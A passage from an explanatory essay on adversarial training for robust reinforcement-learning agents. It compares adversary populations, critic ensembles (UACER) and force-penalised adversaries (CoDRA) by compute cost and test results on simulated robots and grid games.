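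One of the games was Laser Tag, the grid-world game that Lanctot and colleagues had used. In this version, a player who tags the other gains a point and the other loses one. On average, a new adversary needed fewer than 15 million steps to outscore a self-play agent. Czempin and Gleave then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. A new adversary generally needed more steps as the population grew, though the results were noisy and the increases became smaller. With 80 opponents, it needed almost twice as many steps as with self-play.

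The 80 opponents added 2 billion steps to training, while the attacker needed at most about 15 million more. Czempin and Gleave think this overhead is often tolerable, partly because an agent that has converged gains little from further self-play, and spare computing power can be used for more opponents instead.

Adversaries that kept training eventually outscored the PBRL agents on average. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' average score fell after about 20 million steps, so by the end of the attack self-play looked more robust than PBRL. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an adversary against a self-play agent is less stable. Self-play agents ranged from easy to hard to exploit, while results for PBRL agents varied less. A designer who can train only one agent might value that consistency more than the delay before adversaries win.

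Their main measure, the number of training steps an adversary needs before its attack succeeds, suits a policy that someone might attack deliberately, because the policy's owner can limit how often outsiders practise against it. A walking robot faces disturbances such as wind and worn joints, which don't depend on training. For such a robot, the more useful measure is how much reward a strong adversary can remove, however long it trained.

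The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. One player, the defender, knows which landmark is the real target. The aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender, and each player scores by being closer to the target than the other. In the original game, new adversaries failed to exploit self-play agents. Czempin and Gleave therefore added a channel through which each player can send the other any of 50 tokens. The tokens have no effect on the game, so an ideal player would ignore them. With this channel, an adversary in the defender's role reached almost twice the normal score against a self-play aggressor.

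Training the aggressor against two opponents removed most of this weakness. After 25 million steps, a new adversary did about as well against this aggressor as a normal defender did against the self-play aggressor. Using four, eight or sixteen opponents gave no visible improvement over two, even though going from two to sixteen added 350 million steps for each agent. Adversaries that trained for 50 million steps did gain an advantage, but not a large one.

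### Counting the strategies

Czempin and Gleave propose that the useful size of a population depends mainly on how many high-level strategies the environment allows. Simple Push has only a few, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation in the details. If they are right, a robot with many joints doesn't necessarily need a huge population. Each added joint multiplies the number of possible body positions, but it may not add many effective ways to knock the robot over.

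A simple model shows how strongly the best size could vary. Suppose there are d equally common attacks and each adversary settles on one of them at random. On average, n adversaries then cover d·(1 − (1 − 1/d)ⁿ) different attacks:

| Possible attacks | Covered by 3 adversaries | Covered by 11 | Covered by 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 10.5 | 55.2 |

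If adversaries chose attacks independently and with equal odds, three would cover two possible attacks nearly as well as 80 would, but with a hundred possible attacks, even 80 adversaries would miss almost half of them. Real adversaries don't choose independently, because an agent that has learned to resist the common attacks drives them towards rarer ones. This should reduce the number of adversaries needed, while unequal odds increase it. If only 1% of adversaries would find a particular attack, 69 are needed for an even chance that at least one does.

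The proposal is still a guess made after seeing the results. Czempin and Gleave did not count the strategies in either game. Their smallest Laser Tag population was 20, so two opponents might have provided much of the benefit there too. Simple Push may also be a special case, because its weakness appeared only after they added the channel. They mention that a little extra variety in training might fix this kind of weakness. Two opponents that use the tokens differently could teach an agent that the tokens mean nothing, but poor balance is probably harder to fix.

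It's also unclear what either game implies for disturbances, which may allow fewer strategies. Czempin and Gleave suggest this may be why RAP's returns diminished so early. A shortage of strategies would explain a curve that levels off after three adversaries. It explains a falling curve less well, because an extra copy of a well-trained adversary should usually do little harm. Adversaries sharing a fixed number of steps would better explain the fall, but the Hopper results are too noisy to decide.

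In disturbance training, the number of strategies open to an adversary depends partly on the limits the designer sets. An adversary that can push both the foot and the torso has more options than one limited to the foot, and a higher force limit may make new attacks possible. A population size that works for one set of force points may therefore be too small for another.

It might be possible to choose the ensemble's size automatically. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), which is about keeping drones apart when an adversary interferes, compares entropy, a measure of randomness, between the exploration and exploitation phases of learning. It leaves a policy out of the ensemble if the difference is below a threshold. The designer then has to choose the threshold instead of n, and a difference in entropy can't directly show whether an adversary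 exploits a weakness that the others have missed.

### Four methods on one budget

To compare the methods, suppose that each has 10 million steps for training agents and uses ten adversaries, with rollouts of 1,000 steps. ROLAH selects the worst three adversaries and uses the same number of rollouts per adversary for ranking them as for training the agent. GRAD starts with one untrained policy on each side, runs for ten rounds, and estimates each entry of its payoff table from 20 rollouts. These settings are illustrative and differ from those in the original experiments.

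| Method | Agent training | Training per adversary | Ranking and scoring only | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adversary, taking turns (RARL) | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 20 million |
| RAP | 10 million | 1 million | 0 | 10 million |
| ROLAH | 10 million | 1 million on average | 57 million | 77 million |
| PBRL | 10 million | 10 million | 0 | 110 million |
| GRAD | 1 million for each of ten agents | 1 million | 2.4 million | 22.4 million |

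RAP uses the fewest steps because each of its rollouts trains both the agent and an adversary. It uses fewer than even the single-adversary method, which collects separate rollouts for the agent and the adversary.

ROLAH uses most of its steps to choose adversaries. For every three batches that train the agent, it collects 20 for ranking, and only three of those 20 also train an adversary. Dong and colleagues' method could cut its total from 77 million steps to 47 million by using a tenth as many rollouts in the second ranking, but the choice of the worst three would be less reliable.

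GRAD appears to need little training only because its ten agents split the 10 million steps. If each agent needed the full 10 million to learn to walk, and each adversary needed another 10 million to learn to attack, the total would be about 202 million. Starting each new policy from an earlier one could reduce this. The payoff table accounts for only about 2 million of those steps after ten rounds, when it has 121 entries, but it grows with the square of the number of rounds. After 50 rounds it would have 2,601 entries and need 52 million steps.

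Step counts also don't predict running time well. Liang and colleagues report that training GRAD on one V100 data-centre graphics processor took about 20 hours for Hopper, Walker2d or Half-Cheetah, and about 40 hours for Ant or Humanoid. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on each of the first three robots and 20 million on each of the other two, so it ran at roughly 140 steps per second. A RAP run of 70 million steps took about 12 hours on six ordinary processors, or roughly 1,600 steps per second.

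The hardware and software differ too much for a fair comparison, but GRAD took longer with a seventh of the steps. Its recurrent networks and payoff tables probably explain part of the gap. If the reported steps count only the agent's training, the adversaries' training would explain more. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of rounds can be a problem when computing power is limited. Because training took so much computation, they made a first choice of settings on an inverted pendulum, a far simpler task than walking.

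### Testing can cost more than training

The budget above does not include testing the finished agents. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* cites findings that training an adversary can take more samples than the agent needed to learn the original task.

One newly trained adversary is rarely enough to test a policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports an experiment with 432 configurations of PA-AD, a learned attack on the agent's observations. Settings that worked well against one defence often failed against another. In the paper's main evaluation, each agent therefore faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers (432 configurations with three seeds each) and 1,032 attackers of two other types. Earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216. If each PA-AD attacker trained for 1 million steps, a figure assumed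 here for illustration, those attackers alone would take 1.3 billion steps per agent, more than 18 times the length of a RAP training run.

By this standard, the three new adversaries per agent in the PBRL tests are a small sample. The problem is worse when researchers compare population sizes, because the best settings for an attack may depend on how the agent trained. An agent trained against ten adversaries could look more robust than one trained against three only because the attack's settings worked better against the second agent. To prevent this, researchers would have to tune the attack separately for each population size and give each search for settings the same budget.

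### Several critics and one adversary

Improving training with one adversary may take less computation than adding more adversaries. *UACER*, from December 2025, does this with extra critics. A critic is a network that estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The policy learns to prefer actions with high estimates, so errors in the estimates can lead it to choose worse actions. These errors are a particular problem in adversarial training because the adversary keeps changing.

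UACER gives the agent five critics and the adversary another five. It combines each set of five into one estimate:

Q = μ + β·σ

Here μ is the average of the five estimates and σ is their standard deviation. The weight β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. Early in training, the policy therefore favours actions for which the critics' estimates differ, which leads it to explore actions whose values are still uncertain.

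The paper's proof that the combined estimate converges to the true value assumes that the average of the critics is exact, but that average is only unbiased. If five critics make independent errors of typical size σ, their average is still off by about 0.45σ however long training lasts, so the case for UACER depends on its experiments.

These experiments use four simulated robots and run each method with five seeds. The disturbances are forces on the robot's body. After training, each agent faced a new adversary. The table below includes QARL, the method from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, which UACER builds on.

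| Task | RARL | QARL | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | 335 ± 7 |
| Walker | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Hopper | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | 97 ± 17 |
| Half-Cheetah | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 313 ± 30 |

(The paper calls the ± figures standard errors. Five scores that can't be negative and average 107 can't have a standard error of 183, so they are probably standard deviations.)

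The gains are large on three of the tasks and within the spread of results on Half-Cheetah. On the cart-pole and Hopper tasks, the older methods also did poorly in tests that changed the robot's physical properties without any adversary, so UACER's advantage there probably comes largely from learning the task at all. The Walker result, a third higher than RARL's, is better evidence of resistance to attack because the older methods had clearly learned to walk.

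Training with UACER was also steadier on three of the four tasks. On the cart-pole task, for example, the average drop between one evaluation and the next was 17% for UACER and 36% for QARL. On Half-Cheetah, training without an adversary was steadier than UACER.

In UACER, robustness on Walker and Hopper improved up to about five critics and then levelled off or fell, much as it did with the number of adversaries in RAP. The critics all learn from the same data, so this can't be because each one gets a smaller share as more are added. RAP's decline beyond a certain number of adversaries therefore doesn't prove that each adversary had too little data. The number of critics may not be the most important part of UACER, since replacing its formula for combining their estimates with the more usual rule of taking the lowest did more harm than going back to two critics.

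UACER needs no extra environment steps. With 200 iterations, five rollouts per player and at most 500 steps per rollout, a run totals about 1 million steps. RAP's runs were 70 times as long, but the counts aren't directly comparable because UACER's learning algorithm reuses old data and RAP's, PPO, doesn't. UACER does need more gradient updates and memory, because it trains ten critics instead of the four that two players would normally have. *UACER* argues that updating the critics in parallel keeps the running time from rising much, but gives no timings. Its experiments don't include an adversary population.

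### Making force expensive for the adversary

A method from March 2026 changes the adversary's objective instead. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, argue that an unregulated adversary learns to push as hard as it can, which destabilizes training. Their method, called CoDRA, divides the damage by the force used:

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] / E[ Σₜ γᵗ ‖wₜ‖² ]

Here cₜ is the agent's cost at step t, such as how far a pole leans from upright, and wₜ is the adversary's force. The agent tries to lower J and the adversary tries to raise it. If the adversary doubles its force at every step, the denominator quadruples, so J rises only if the cost more than quadruples.

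Balancing a pole has some cost even when nothing disturbs it, so the ratio J, taken literally, grows without limit as the force shrinks to zero. The adversary could then do best by hardly pushing at all. In practice, the training updates add 1 to the estimated size of both the cost and the squared force. Lee and Lee do this to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, but it also changes the adversary's incentive.

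Suppose the cost is c₀ + g·W, where W is the total squared force, c₀ is the cost without a disturbance and g measures the agent's sensitivity. The adversary then gains from pushing harder only if g is greater than 1 + c₀. With an offset of 0.1 instead of 1, g would have to exceed 1 + 10c₀. In this simple case the offset sets the balance between damage and force, although Lee and Lee present CoDRA as needing no parameter for that.

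They trained agents on two balancing tasks, with 100,000 steps and 20 seeds for each method. On the harder task, a cart balances two poles joined end to end, and the rollout ends if they fall. In the tests, a constant sideways force pushed on the upper pole. The table gives the average cost, so lower is better:

| Force | CoDRA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
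| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

The improvement is clear up to a force of 4, where CoDRA's agents fell in 8% of rollouts and RARL's fell in more than half. At 6, above the training limit of 5, the difference is marginal. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of pole masses, but its average over all nine was not clearly better than that of agents trained with random forces.

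On the easier task, with a single pole and no early termination, RARL's average cost was lower than CoDRA's both without a disturbance (0.59 against 1.91) and under the strongest force (28.5 against 34.1), but neither difference was statistically significant. Lee and Lee conclude that regulating the adversary helps most on tasks where an unregulated one would damage training most.

The agents trained with random forces faced a new random push at every step and no learned adversary. On the harder task, they beat all the other methods except CoDRA in most conditions. Random forces take almost no compute to simulate. A comparison of population sizes should include them, because a population is only worth its extra training if it beats random pushes.

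CoDRA adds only one critic, which estimates the adversary's future use of force. But the tests used fixed forces and altered masses, so they don't measure how much a newly trained adversary could reduce the finished agent's performance. Lee and Lee cite RAP but don't compare CoDRA with a population of adversaries.

Neither method directly addresses the problem in the wind example, because an adversary with better critics, or one penalized for the force it uses, can still push from the same side throughout training. UACER's results against fresh adversaries suggest that steadier learning partly fixes this in practice. To test whether steadier learning can replace a population, one could train UACER with one adversary and with three, using the same learning algorithm and the same total number of environment steps, and then attack both sets of agents with separately tuned fresh adversaries.
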